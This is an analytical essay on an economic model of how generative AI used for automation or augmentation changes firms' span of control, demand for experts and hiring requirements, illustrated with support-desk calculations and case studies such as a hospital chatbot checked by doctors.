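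Much therefore depends on whether checking a task requires being able to do it. This is plausible for a legal argument, but less so for a program that either passes its tests or fails them. Suppose any agent could spot a bad reply and take any they couldn't redo to the specialist for the usual 15 minutes. With the AI answering 90% of tickets, it would be cheapest for the company to hire agents who know only about 13% of the problem range. The span would be 4.8 instead of 12, and automation would have lowered the skill the company hires for.

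Xu and colleagues keep this assumption but change several others. In numerical examples, the span still narrows and then widens if the machine makes fewer errors as its capability grows, and if the firm has to pay for a more capable machine.

### When the expert layer disappears

If worker time falls far enough, the firm does best to hire only workers who know everything. They never need to ask for help, so the expert layer disappears. This happens when W falls to x0, or equivalently when

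r ≥ (1 − x0)/(1 − t_v − h·t_r).

With the values in the table, the expert layer never quite disappears. Even if the machine did every task, checking and redoing would take 0.56 units of worker time, which is above the 0.41 limit for the layer to disappear. The error rate would have to be below 0.8% and the machine would have to do nearly every task. Easier checking makes a large difference. If t_v is 0.3 instead of 0.4 and the error rate is 5%, the layer disappears when the machine does about 90% of tasks.

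The people who remain in that firm know as much as the experts did and earn the same pay, but none of them works in the expert's role. The firm needed 0.297 experts per unit of output before AI and now needs 0.41 of these people, or 37% more. The span of control is no longer a useful measure here, since there are no experts to divide the number of workers by.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar kind of company, with "minimal human headcount but maximum human expertise". It also points out a problem the model leaves out. If machines do the entry-level work that people used to learn from, companies may later lack the experts they need to check the machines.

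Firms might also stop checking every output once errors become rare enough. Lijo calculates when this would make sense. Suppose checking an output for errors takes five minutes on average, fixing an error takes ten, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every output stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is this low, a firm would first have to check about 350 outputs and find no errors.

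A firm that stopped checking would need only 1 − r units of worker time, apart from whatever it takes to deal with uncaught errors, and the skill floor would no longer apply. With the table's other values, the expert layer would disappear when the machine did 59% of tasks.

### Why fewer errors can narrow the span

When machines take over routine tasks and workers correct the machines' errors, a more accurate machine often reduces the number of workers each expert can supervise, even though it leaves fewer problems to sort out. The firm needs fewer workers to redo the machine's output, but experts still get the same questions about the tasks the machine cannot do.

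If the machine does 90% of tasks, expert time is at its floor of 0.05 per unit of output whatever the error rate. The span is 15.0 workers per expert at an error rate of 40%, 12.1 at 20%, and 9.2 if the machine makes no errors. The span is wider when the machine makes more errors because the firm employs more workers to correct them.

If the machine does 60% of tasks, the number of workers each expert can supervise falls from 3.68 at an error rate of 20% to about 3.39 at 8%. At error rates below 8%, the firm hires workers who know more than the minimum the machine requires. Their referrals then fall faster than worker time does, and the span rises to 3.50 when there are no errors.

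Xu and colleagues keep validation time fixed as accuracy improves, but in Lijo's model people sensibly spend less time looking for errors when errors are rarer. With the five-minute search time above, a tenfold fall in the error rate removes about 11.5 minutes of checking per output, as long as checking is still worthwhile. Better accuracy would then save workers time on checking as well as redoing, narrowing the span further while the floor binds.

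### Does the firm still need as many experts?

In Xu and colleagues' formulas, worker-level automation never raises expert time per unit of output. That time is (1 − x)t_c, and the firm never chooses workers who know less than before. In the table, expert time has already fallen by 16% when the span reaches its lowest point, and the span narrows only because worker time falls faster. Xu and colleagues conclude that in all four cases the demand for experts may stay stable or even rise in the early stages of adoption, but their formulas do not support this for worker-level automation.

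Expert time would stay the same if the company kept its existing workers, as it might when it has bought the AI but not yet changed whom it hires. If the AI answered 40% of tickets, the span would then fall to about 2.8. Expert time could rise if checking the AI's replies required no special knowledge. In the earlier example where any agent can spot a bad reply, an AI that answers 43% of tickets would lead the company to hire agents who know much less, and the company would then need 7% more specialist time than before AI.

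In Rost and Stephany's survey, about 25% of firms that hire experienced staff expected AI to reduce this hiring over the next two years, 10% expected an increase, and most expected no effect. Rost and Stephany had expected managers to predict more hiring of experienced staff because of AI. For entry-level staff, 31% expected a reduction and about 6% an increase. These results resemble the first rows of the table, where the firm needs less of both kinds of labour but cuts worker time more.

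The comparison is loose, however, because the managers forecast hiring rather than reporting actual hiring, and they gave only the direction of the change. "Experienced" staff also include both experts and people who would count as knowledgeable workers in the model.

These results all assume that output is fixed. If the firm sells more because its costs have fallen, it may need more experts in total even though it needs less expert time per unit. If the AI answers 43% of tickets, the support company's pay per ticket falls by 12%, and it would have to handle 19% more tickets to keep all its specialists busy. If the AI answers 90%, pay per ticket falls by about a quarter, but the company would need almost six times as many tickets.

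Growth alone does not change the number of agents per specialist in this model, because twice as many tickets require twice as many of both. Growth can explain why a company that automates hires more experts, but not why each expert supervises more or fewer workers.

It is unclear whether growing firms keep more of their experienced staff. In the German survey, 16% of firms with rising revenue expected AI to increase their hiring of experienced people, compared with 10% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. The difference was not statistically significant, and the growing firms were also more likely to expect cuts.

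## When machines help with the problems workers would bring to experts

A company can also use AI on the hard tickets that agents would otherwise bring to a specialist. This covers the other three cases that Xu and colleagues distinguish: worker-level augmentation, expert-level automation and expert-level augmentation.

Agents still handle every ticket themselves under all three arrangements, so the company needs as many agents as before. The span changes only because expert time per ticket changes.

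The examples below keep k = 0.8 and w = 0.25 but use longer referrals, with t_c = 0.8 and t_v = 0.3. Xu and colleagues use these values to illustrate expert-level automation, and I add an error rate of 10%. At the support desk, an agent spends 30 minutes on a ticket, and a specialist spends 24 minutes explaining a solution or 9 minutes checking an AI answer. Because referrals are long, knowledgeable agents are worth paying for. Before AI, the company does best with agents who solve 65% of tickets alone, and it needs 280 specialists for 1,000 agents, a span of 3.57.

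### Why experts do the checking

Agents can check an AI's replies to easy tickets because they could have written those replies themselves. They can't check its replies to tickets beyond their knowledge, so Xu and colleagues assume that a specialist checks all of those.

Two studies of people using AI assistants support this assumption. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students notice obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones, such as flawed reasoning, in subjects they know less well. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) found in a test-taking experiment that experts were more likely than non-experts to recognise and ignore an assistant's false answers. But some answers are easy to judge without expertise. If the AI suggests a repair and the customer's database starts working again, the agent may not need a specialist to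 confirm it.

Checking an answer takes the specialist less time than explaining one, provided that the AI is right often enough. The specialist spends nine minutes on each check and, one time in ten, another 24 minutes helping the agent correct an error. That averages 11.4 minutes, against 24 for an ordinary referral. In general, AI answers save expert time if t_v + h·t_c is less than t_c, or

h < 1 − t_v/t_c.

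Here the limit is 62.5%. If checking took as long as explaining, even an AI that never made a mistake would save nothing.

The formula assumes that experts catch every error. Xu and colleagues themselves mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for filing AI-generated citations to cases that didn't exist, which the lawyers had wrongly confirmed as real. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts catch errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right.

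If the specialists at the support desk were no better than this, they would spend 12.2 minutes per AI answer instead of 11.4, because they would also "correct" good answers. About 5.6% of AI answers would reach customers with an error. Using the AI would still be worthwhile unless each missed error cost the company more than about 4.6 times the value of a solved ticket. Specialists may well do better, since whether a database works is less a matter of opinion than the quality of teaching.

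### AI that helps workers beyond their own knowledge

In worker-level augmentation, AI works alongside the worker, as a coding assistant does. Xu and colleagues mention law firms where paralegals use the AI tool Harvey to draft complex documents that used to require an experienced lawyer.

The capability r now means the share of problems beyond a worker's knowledge that the worker can attempt with AI. If r is 0.5, an agent who can solve 40% of tickets alone can attempt 70% with AI, and one who can solve 80% alone can attempt 90%, so the agent who knows less gains more.

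Experts validate the answers that workers produce with AI and handle the remaining hard problems as ordinary referrals. For each problem that a worker cannot solve alone, the average expert time is

T = r(t_v + h·t_c) + (1 − r)t_c.

Putting T in place of t_c in the two-layer model gives

x = aT and span = 1/((1 − aT)T),

where a is still an expert's pay divided by k, or 0.8125. As long as the error rate is below the limit, T is less than t_c, so the firm hires workers who know less than before. Xu and colleagues call this *deskilling*. The term refers to the knowledge a firm looks for when it hires, not to people forgetting what they know, although Xu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reliance on AI can erode workers' expertise over time.

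| Share of hard problems AI helps with (r) | Expert time per hard problem (T) | Worker knowledge (x) | Expert time per worker | Total pay per problem | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.280 | 0.601 | 3.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.299 | 0.580 | 3.34 |
| 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.308 | 0.550 | 3.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.304 | 0.527 | 3.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.289 | 0.495 | 3.46 |
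| Close to 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.263 | 0.459 | 3.81 |

The span first narrows from 3.57 to 3.25 agents per specialist, when AI helps with about 44% of hard tickets. A company with 1,000 agents would then need 308 specialists instead of 280. Specialists spend 23% less time on each hard ticket, but agents can't solve 50% of tickets alone, up from 35%. Total pay per ticket still falls by 8.5%, because the company pays each agent 16% less.

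The span stops narrowing when workers know half of the problem range. Worker knowledge, x, falls in proportion to T, so a 1% cut in T lowers x by 1%. When x is above one half, this increases the number of hard problems by more than 1%, which outweighs the time saved on each. When x is below one half, the number rises by less than 1%, so the span widens. In the example, the span returns to 3.57 when r reaches about 0.88, at which point agents solve only 35% of tickets alone.

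The span also depends on how quickly the company changes its hiring. If it introduces AI that helps with 44% of hard tickets and keeps its existing agents, one specialist can support 4.6 agents. As less knowledgeable agents replace those who leave, the span shrinks to 3.25. A company that measured the effect of AI in the first few months could therefore cut too many specialists.

The need to check answers accounts for part of the narrowing. If the company sent AI-assisted replies to customers unchecked and lost the value of the wrong ones, the span would be about 3.8 with r at 0.44, which is wider than before AI. But in the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues found that requiring experts to check AI-assisted work can also widen the span. If checks are expensive enough, the firm hires workers who know more so that they need AI less often, and these workers also bring fewer questions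 to experts.

#### When workers also get faster

The deskilling result depends on the assumption that AI helps only with problems beyond a worker's knowledge. But coding assistants also speed up work programmers already know how to do. In an extension of the model, Xu and colleagues find that this gives the firm a reason to hire workers who know more, because AI speeds up a larger part of their work.

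A fairly small gain in speed is enough to reverse the deskilling in the example. With r at 0.44, the company would look for agents with more knowledge than it did before AI if the AI made them more than about 19% faster on tickets they could solve alone. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which consultants who used AI worked about 25% faster. That figure isn't limited to tasks the consultants already knew how to do, but it suggests that the reversal could happen in practice.

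#### A firm that says it is lowering its requirements

The IT services company Cognizant describes a hiring policy that resembles deskilling. Its chief executive, Ravi Kumar, told Fortune (2025) that the company was hiring more school graduates than ever and that its workforce pyramid would become "broader and shorter". *Cognizant CEO is swimming against the tide on AI* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company hired 20,000 entry-level graduates in 2025 and expected to hire more in 2026. Two new kinds of job are open to people without a technical background, such as history graduates who can work with AI agents.

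Kumar also expects many "validation and verification jobs" but leaner middle layers. With more junior staff and fewer managers, each manager would supervise more people. In the example, this happens only when AI can help with nearly nine in ten hard problems. But the middle layers of a company with 350,000 employees include many people who don't answer technical questions, and Kumar was describing a plan, not a measured result. His account is better evidence that a firm may lower its entry requirements than that its experts will have less to do.

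### AI that answers in the expert's place

In expert-level automation, a worker who gets stuck asks the AI first. The AI can solve problems up to difficulty r, and a human expert answers questions about anything harder. An expert also validates the result each time a worker uses the AI's answer. Expert time per worker is

(1 − r)t_c + (r − x)(t_v + h·t_c).

The first part is the time experts spend on problems that are too hard for the AI. The second is the time they spend checking and correcting its answers to the workers' other questions.

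This AI is useful only if it can solve problems that the workers who consult it can't. The company's agents can handle the easiest 65% of the problem range, so an AI that covers only the easiest 50% can't answer any of their questions. To benefit from the AI, the company would have to hire agents who can handle less than 50%. Hiring agents who know only slightly less than the current ones would leave the company worse off.

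| Worker knowledge (x), with AI that covers half the range | Expert time per worker | Total pay per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (as before AI) | 0.280 | 0.601 |
| 0.50 (workers know as much as the AI) | 0.400 | 0.610 |
| 0.31 (the best level with AI) | 0.473 | 0.595 |

If agents' knowledge falls from 65% to 50%, the company pays for more ordinary referrals and still has no use for the AI. Below 50%, each additional question goes to the AI and takes the specialist an average of 11.4 minutes instead of 24. The company therefore either keeps its existing agents and ignores the AI, or hires agents who know far less.

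The best level of worker knowledge with the AI is

x = a(t_v + h·t_c),

which is 0.31 in the example. It does not depend on r. When the company lowers its requirements slightly, the tickets that agents can no longer solve are the easiest ones they ask about. The AI can already answer these, and checking its answers takes the same time however much else it knows. A more capable AI leaves the skill the company looks for unchanged.

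#### Why the firm adopts even though it needs more experts

Two conditions must hold for the firm to adopt. The error rate must be below 1 − t_v/t_c, as with AI that helps workers directly, and the AI must also know enough:

r > a(t_c + t_v + h·t_c)/2.

This threshold is about 0.48, halfway between the old and new levels of worker knowledge, 0.65 and 0.31. If the AI's range ends there, the company saves as much as it loses by using less knowledgeable agents. It saves money on tickets the AI can answer, because checking an answer costs less than paying agents to know it. It loses money on tickets that the old agents could solve but neither the AI nor the new agents can, because these now take 24 minutes of a specialist's time.

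At the threshold, the span drops from 3.57 to about 2.08 agents per specialist, so the company needs 481 specialists per 1,000 agents instead of 280, an increase of 72%. Pay per agent falls by 0.131, from 0.419 to 0.288, while the extra 0.201 of a specialist per agent costs 0.201 × 0.65, also 0.131. Just above the threshold, the savings on agents' pay exceed the cost of the extra specialists.

| Top of the AI's range (r) | Worker knowledge (x) | Expert time per worker | Total pay per problem | Span |
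|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.48 (no adoption) | 0.65 | 0.280 | 0.601 | 3.57 |
| Just above 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.481 | 0.601 | 2.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.431 | 0.568 | 2.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.347 | 0.513 | 2.88 |
| 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.279 | 0.470 | 3.58 |

As the AI becomes able to answer more problems after adoption, some referrals that took 24 minutes become 11.4-minute checks, and the span widens steadily. But the span returns to its pre-AI level only when the AI can answer about 96% of the problem range. Between 48% and 96%, the company employs more specialists per agent than before AI and still makes more profit.

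A company that kept its old agents would not see a drop like this. The AI would be useless to those agents until it could solve more than 65% of problems, and after that the company's specialists would have less to do. With r at 0.8, the span would be 4.6 with the old agents and 2.88 with the best choice of new ones.

The sudden drop comes from an assumption about which workers the AI helps. When AI helps workers directly, Xu and colleagues assume that it extends every worker's range, even that of an agent who already knows a lot. When AI replaces the expert, they assume that its range is fixed, so an agent who knows as much as the AI gains nothing. In practice, an agent might use the same chatbot both ways. Whether a firm should expect a gradual or a sudden change therefore depends more on whether the tool helps its best workers than on whether the firm calls it an assistant or a virtual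 expert.

#### Chatbots with experts behind them

An eye hospital in Bangalore has tried a similar arrangement with patients and their relatives rather than workers. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes how 318 people used a chatbot over 24 weeks to ask about cataract surgery. The chatbot answered within seconds and marked each answer as unverified. A doctor or patient coordinator then confirmed or corrected it.

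Experts corrected 15% of the medical answers and accepted the rest as accurate and complete. They corrected 28% of the answers about practical matters such as scheduling and insurance. The researchers found made-up information in the answers to only five queries, and about three-quarters of the corrections added new information. The error rate h in the model should therefore include incomplete answers as well as false ones, because both take up an expert's time.

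The hospital also added the experts' corrections to the chatbot's knowledge base, so one correction could prevent others later. The share of answers that experts accepted rose from 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. If every rejected answer needed correction and took as long as at the support desk, average expert time per answer would fall from 17.3 minutes to 12.7. The share of rejected answers fell by more than half, but expert time would fall by only about a quarter because experts still have to check every answer.

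Experts verified about 92% of responses. Sachdeva and colleagues report that experts often overlooked questions about a particular patient's circumstances. Correcting answers to those questions would not improve the knowledge base or save the experts work later.

*ASHABot* (2024) describes another chatbot in India, which answers community health workers' questions without routine checks. It uses material that doctors have selected and forwards a question to nurses only when it finds no answer there. In a test with 197 common questions, the chatbot couldn't answer 76, so nurses would have had to deal with 39% of the questions. But the system asks several nurses and combines their replies. If it asked three nurses each time, the 76 questions would require 228 replies, more than the 197 needed if one nurse answered each question.

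Whether a firm should check every answer depends on how much errors cost. At the support desk, checking and correcting costs about 0.25 of specialist pay per AI answer. When one answer in ten is wrong, this is worthwhile only if an unchecked error would cost more than about 2.5 times the value of a solved ticket. A hospital could easily lose that much from an error, but a company answering password questions might not.

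Some arrangements combine features that Xu and colleagues treat separately. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that questions a patient by text but leaves any individual medical advice to a physician. In a randomised study of simulated consultations, the supervising physicians strongly preferred its work to that of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians under the same restrictions. The AI does work that would otherwise go to less senior staff, but an expert checks it. Each expert would then supervise fewer workers, because the clinic would need fewer of them and its experts would have more to check.

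### AI that helps experts answer faster

In expert-level augmentation, workers still bring their questions to a human expert, who uses AI to find information or draft a solution. The AI cuts the time for a referral by a share r. If its output is wrong, the expert goes back to the ordinary method and spends the full t_c as well. Average expert time per referral is therefore

T = (1 − r)t_c + h·t_c = (1 − r + h)t_c.

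The firm gains if h is less than r, so it can accept a higher error rate from a more capable AI. But when AI helps workers directly, the highest error rate the firm can accept does not depend on how capable the AI is.

Suppose AI halves the time a specialist needs for a referral, from 24 minutes to 12. If one answer in ten is wrong, a tenth of referrals take another 24 minutes, so the average is 14.4 minutes. If the company kept its old agents, each specialist could support six of them instead of 3.6. But quicker referrals make it profitable to hire agents who know less, again according to x = aT. With agents who solve 39% of tickets alone instead of 65%, each specialist can support 3.4, slightly fewer than before AI.

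The span formula is also the same as for AI that helps workers, 1/((1 − aT)T), so the span again narrows to 3.25 when T falls to about 0.62, at an r of about 0.33. The span returns to 3.57 when r is about 0.56 and reaches 5.2 when r is 0.8. It can widen further than with AI that helps workers because the formula has no fixed checking time for every answer.

That is a generous assumption, since an expert has to read a draft before deciding whether to use it. The saving r in the model is net of this reading time, so it may be close to zero even when the drafts are good. Doctors face this problem when they use AI to draft replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that time savings were inconsistent. In one study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI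 for drafting responses*, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In the model, a firm with those results would have no reason to change whom it hires, and its span would stay the same.

### How fewer errors affect the span when experts check

When workers check the AI's answers to easy tickets, fewer AI errors often narrow the span because the company needs fewer workers to redo the AI's work. When experts do the checking, fewer errors free some of their time, which would always widen the span if workers knew as much as before. But the company also responds by hiring workers who know less, and their extra questions use up some or all of the time saved.

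Suppose AI helps agents with 90% of the tickets they can't solve alone, and its error rate falls from 10% to zero. Specialists no longer have AI errors to correct, so the span rises from 3.6 to 4.35 if the agents stay the same. The company then hires agents it expects to solve 28% of tickets alone, down from 34%. This lowers the span to about 4.0, canceling about half of the gain.

When AI makes many errors, reducing them can narrow the span, because hiring less knowledgeable agents can outweigh the time saved on corrections. In the same example, a fall in the error rate from 50% to 37% narrows the span from 3.33 to 3.25 agents per specialist. Specialists spend less time on each hard ticket, but agents know 50% of the problem range instead of 58%, so they have more hard tickets. Further improvements in the AI widen the span.

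The pattern is similar when AI answers in the specialist's place and covers 80% of the problem range. The span is 3.1 at an error rate of 50%, 2.8 at 24%, and 3.06 if the AI makes no errors. Although the span is almost the same at error rates of 50% and zero, the share of tickets that agents solve alone falls from 57% to 24%.

These calculations assume that experts check just as carefully when errors are rare. Bastani and Cachon (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, argue that keeping people vigilant can become more expensive as AI makes fewer mistakes. A specialist who has approved hundreds of good answers in a row has little reason to spend nine minutes on the next one. The company might have to pay specialists extra for careful checks, or plant errors to test them, and the model includes neither cost.

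## When the span narrows before it widens, and how far it can widen

In Xu and colleagues' formulas, whether the span narrows at first as AI improves depends on how much workers could do alone before AI. Where automating workers' tasks narrows the span at first, AI assistance widens it, and vice versa. The formulas therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the span first narrows and then widens in all four cases.

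### Why one firm cannot show both patterns

In worker-level automation and in both forms of augmentation, the firm's best choice of workers leads to the same formula:

span = a / (x(1 − x)),

where x is the share of problems workers can solve alone and a is an expert's pay divided by k. (In worker-level automation, this holds until the skill floor binds.) The span is at its narrowest when x is one half, and it widens as x moves away from one half in either direction.

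Worker-level automation leads the firm to hire workers who know more, so x rises from its starting level, x0, whereas augmentation leads it to hire workers who know less, so x falls. The span therefore narrows first under worker-level automation only if x0 is below one half, and under augmentation only if x0 is above one half.

Because x0 equals a·t_c, the dividing line can also be written as a referral length, t_c = k/(k + 2w). With the pay levels used so far (k = 0.8 and w = 0.25), this is about 0.62. If a ticket takes an agent 30 minutes, that is 18.5 minutes of a specialist's time. The table compares two support desks, one on each side of that line. In both, a specialist needs nine minutes to check an AI answer, and one answer in ten is wrong.

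| Use of AI | 15-minute referrals (x0 = 0.41, span 3.37) | 24-minute referrals (x0 = 0.65, span 3.57) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker-level automation | Narrows to 3.25, then widens | Widens from the start |
| Worker-level augmentation | Widens from the start | Narrows to 3.25, then widens |
| Expert-level augmentation | Widens from the start | Narrows to 3.25, then widens |
| Expert-level automation | Drops to 2.87 on adoption, then widens | Drops to 2.08 on adoption, then widens |

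Only expert-level automation narrows the span at both desks. In that case, the firm switches in one step to workers who know much less, so the span narrows whatever the starting value of x0.

The paper gives these conditions, but its abstract and summary of findings leave them out. The proof for worker-level automation shows that the span widens throughout when t_c is k/(k + 2w) or more. Two propositions in the appendices give the opposite condition for worker-level augmentation, and a third gives that condition for expert-level augmentation, but with t_c multiplied by 1 + h. The main text says only that the span narrows until AI reaches a certain capability. For firms whose span widens throughout, that capability is zero or negative.

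The conflict is easy to miss because the paper's figures describe different firms. With the values Xu and colleagues chose, x0 is 0.41 in the figure for worker-level automation, 0.65 for worker-level augmentation and 0.75 for expert-level augmentation. Each firm is on the side of the line where its span narrows before it widens.

Xu and colleagues warn firms not to flatten their hierarchies early, because they may need experts as much as before or more while AI is still improving. This warning is right for a desk with 24-minute referrals that gives its agents an AI assistant. At a desk with 15-minute referrals, the same assistant reduces the specialist time needed per agent from the start, even after the company has hired less knowledgeable agents.

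A firm can also use AI in both ways at once. Xu and colleagues note that one product may combine several of their cases. Suppose AI answers enough easy tickets to cut agents' time per ticket by 10% and helps with enough hard ones to cut specialists' time per hard ticket by 10%. The two effects on x cancel out. The company hires agents with the same knowledge as before and needs 10% fewer agents and 10% fewer specialists, so its span does not change.

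### How large the dip is

At its lowest point, where x is one half, the span is 4a. Compared with the span before AI, this is a fall of

(1 − 2x0)².

The span falls by 3.5% when x0 is 0.41 and by 9% when it is 0.65. Both changes are smaller than the 11% rise in Gallup's average span between 2024 and 2025, so a firm would have trouble telling them from ordinary changes in its staffing. The fall is larger when x0 is further from one half. In Xu and colleagues' illustration of expert-level augmentation, where x0 is 0.75, the span falls by a quarter.

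With worker-level automation, the span often falls less than the formula allows, because workers have to know enough to check the machine. If agents start by solving only 20% of tickets alone, the formula gives a fall of 36%. But with the checking times and error rate used earlier for worker-level automation, workers reach this skill floor once the machine does about 22% of tasks. By then the span has fallen by only 7%, and it widens from that point on.

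The drop in expert-level automation follows a different formula and can be much larger. Let q be the time an expert needs to check and correct an AI answer, divided by the time for an ordinary referral. At the point of adoption, expert time per worker rises by the proportion

x0(1 − q²) / (2(1 − x0)).

At the desk with 24-minute referrals, q is 0.475 and expert time rises by 72%, which cuts the span by 42%. Checking saves less at the desk with 15-minute referrals, so q is 0.7, expert time rises by 17% and the span falls by 15%. A company would notice either change, so expert-level automation is the easiest of the four cases to test against data.

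### The dip does not depend on AI making mistakes

Xu and colleagues attribute the new patterns in their model to two features of generative AI: it makes mistakes that people have to check for, and firms can use it in different ways. Only the second is necessary for the span to narrow before it widens. If the machine never fails and nobody has to check its work, automating agents' tasks at the desk with 15-minute referrals still narrows the span from 3.37 to 3.25. The low point comes sooner, when the machine does 19% of tasks instead of 43%.

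The same is true of augmentation. At the desk with 24-minute referrals, the span reaches its low point when a perfect assistant that needs no checking helps with 23% of hard tickets, instead of 44%. Any technology that shortened referrals from 24 minutes to 18.5 would have the same effect. That includes the chat programs and intranets that Bloom and colleagues had in mind when they argued, before generative AI, that easier communication could move the span either way.

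The AI's errors and the work of checking it affect whether the firm adopts AI and how good the AI must be before the span starts to widen. In expert-level automation, they also make the initial drop in the span smaller. If specialists didn't need to check the AI, the firm would do best to hire agents who know nothing, and the span would fall by 48% on adoption instead of 42%.

### What happens when the model changes

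In one of several extensions, Xu and colleagues let the AI become more accurate as it becomes more capable, with an error rate of b(1 − r), where b is a constant. Worker-level augmentation still narrows the span at first under the same condition as before. In expert-level automation, fewer errors lead the firm to keep lowering the knowledge it looks for, and they conclude that the span keeps narrowing for a while after the drop.

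Whether the span narrows before it widens also depends on the numbers. In their example, the span narrows until the AI covers about 64% of the problem range. At the desk with 24-minute referrals and b at 0.5, the company adopts the AI when it covers 52% of the range, and the span widens from then on.

In worker-level augmentation, speed gains matter more, because they give the firm a reason to hire workers who know more. Xu and colleagues find three patterns in their numerical examples:

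- With small gains in speed, the span still narrows and then widens.
- With medium gains, it widens and then narrows, because the firm first hires better workers to make use of the speed and later lets AI replace some of their knowledge.
- With large gains, it widens steadily until the firm no longer needs experts.

The dip disappears if the assistant also makes agents a little faster on the tickets they could already solve. At the desk with 24-minute referrals, an assistant that only helps with 40% of hard tickets narrows the span from 3.57 to 3.25. If it also makes agents 8% faster on the easier tickets, the span is 3.55, almost what it was before AI. If it makes them 16% faster, the span is 4.0. An assistant that helps with hard tickets would probably save some time on easy ones too, so the early narrowing under worker-level augmentation may be rare in practice.

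In a further extension, the firm pays for capability, and the cost rises with the square of r. This removes the drop in expert-level automation, because the firm skips the levels of capability that would make its span narrower than before AI. At the desk with 24-minute referrals, the firm buys nothing until the price has fallen far enough, then goes straight to an AI that covers about 96% of the problem range. At that point the span is the same as before AI, and it widens as capability gets cheaper.

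This result applies to companies that build or commission their own systems. A company that rents a standard chatbot can't choose how capable the chatbot is, so it could still see the drop.

### Which assumptions produce the result

The dividing line of one half comes from two convenient assumptions: problems of every difficulty are equally common, and pay rises with the square of knowledge. If pay rose with the cube of knowledge instead, the span would be narrowest when workers know two-thirds of the range. A firm whose workers solve 60% of problems alone would then be below the dividing line instead of above it, so automation would narrow its span at first, and augmentation would widen it.

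Easy problems are probably more common than hard ones at most support desks. Suppose problems become steadily rarer as they get harder, and the hardest almost never occur. Workers who know half of the difficulty range can then solve 75% of the problems that arrive, and the span is narrowest at that point. A manager therefore can't predict whether the span will narrow or widen just by checking whether workers solve more than half of their problems alone.

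The opposition between automation and augmentation is more robust. Let P be an expert's pay, g(x) how common problems of difficulty x are, R(x) the share of problems harder than x, and m(x) the extra pay for slightly more knowledge. When the firm chooses its workers to minimise cost, the span is

P·g(x) / (R(x)·m(x))

under both worker-level automation and augmentation. Automation raises x and augmentation lowers it whatever the shape of these curves. A small improvement in AI therefore pushes the span in opposite directions in the two cases, unless the firm happens to start exactly at a turning point.

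The steep widening of the span late in worker-level automation also requires the skill floor, but the assumption that experts know everything matters little. Xu and colleagues show that before AI, a firm would choose such experts even without that assumption if k is less than 1/t_c, and k is well below that threshold at both desks.

The restriction to two layers is harder to assess. In a firm with three layers, people in the middle answer questions from below and send their own questions upwards, so AI could widen one span while narrowing the other.

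### How far the span can widen

Having to check AI answers limits the span even if the AI can attempt every problem. At the desk with 24-minute referrals, the span can't exceed 3.8 under either worker-level augmentation or expert-level automation, even with the best choice of agents. Cutting the basic check from nine minutes to 4.5 would raise this limit to 5.3. If the company kept its old agents, who ask fewer questions, the limit would be 7.5 with nine-minute checks.

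With expert-level augmentation, only errors limit the span. If one answer in ten is wrong, an expert can supervise at most about 13 workers. With worker-level automation, the span has no limit, because referrals disappear as the machine's share of tasks approaches 100%.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, gives a more general way to think about such limits. Each worker takes up a share c of a manager's time, so the manager can supervise at most 1/c workers. AI reduces this share according to

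c = f + (c0 − f)/(1 + γK).

Here c0 is the share of an expert's time that each worker takes before AI, K is the amount of AI the firm has for coordinating work, and γ measures how effective that AI is. The floor f is the part of that share that AI can't remove. As K grows, the share c falls towards f, and the span rises towards 1/f.

Suppose each worker takes four hours of a manager's 40-hour week, so c0 is 0.1. If 48 minutes of those four hours must stay with the manager, f is 0.02.

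| AI for coordination (γK) | Time per worker with the floor | Span with the floor | Span without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 16.7 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 25 | 40 |
| 9 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 36 | 100 |
| 99 | 50 minutes | 48 | 1,000 |

With the floor, the span cannot exceed 50 workers per manager, however much AI the firm adds. Without a floor, the span grows indefinitely. The two cases look similar at first, so a firm that went from ten workers per manager to 17 could not conclude that it would ever reach 100.

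In Farach's model, the span never narrows, because the firm cannot respond by hiring workers who need more help. The formula therefore fits a firm better while it keeps its existing workers than after it changes whom it hires.

#### What the floor stands for

Farach means decisions with serious consequences where trying the alternatives first is too expensive, too slow or impossible. At the support desk, a specialist might have to decide whether to restore a customer's database from yesterday's backup and lose a day of orders. Choosing between two repairs would not count if the company could test both on a copy, because AI could run the tests.

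The floor caps the span only if it applies to each worker. If a manager spends ten hours a week on reports that take the same time regardless of team size, the initial span in the example falls from ten to 7.5, but the span can still grow without limit if f is zero. Coaching prevents this because it takes time for every worker.

Coaching would also cut the widest spans in Xu and colleagues' model. When a machine does 90% of the agents' tasks, their formulas give a span of 12.1 agents per specialist. Adding coaching that takes 5% of a specialist's week for each agent reduces it to 7.5. Before AI, the same coaching would reduce the span only from 3.4 to 2.9, because referrals take up most of a specialist's time. As AI removes referrals, the span depends more on specialists' other work.

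#### Evidence for a floor

Farach assumes the floor and does not measure it. The previous version of the paper had no floor, so spans grew without limit. Whether the theory predicts a maximum span therefore depends on the floor, which nobody has yet estimated for any firm.

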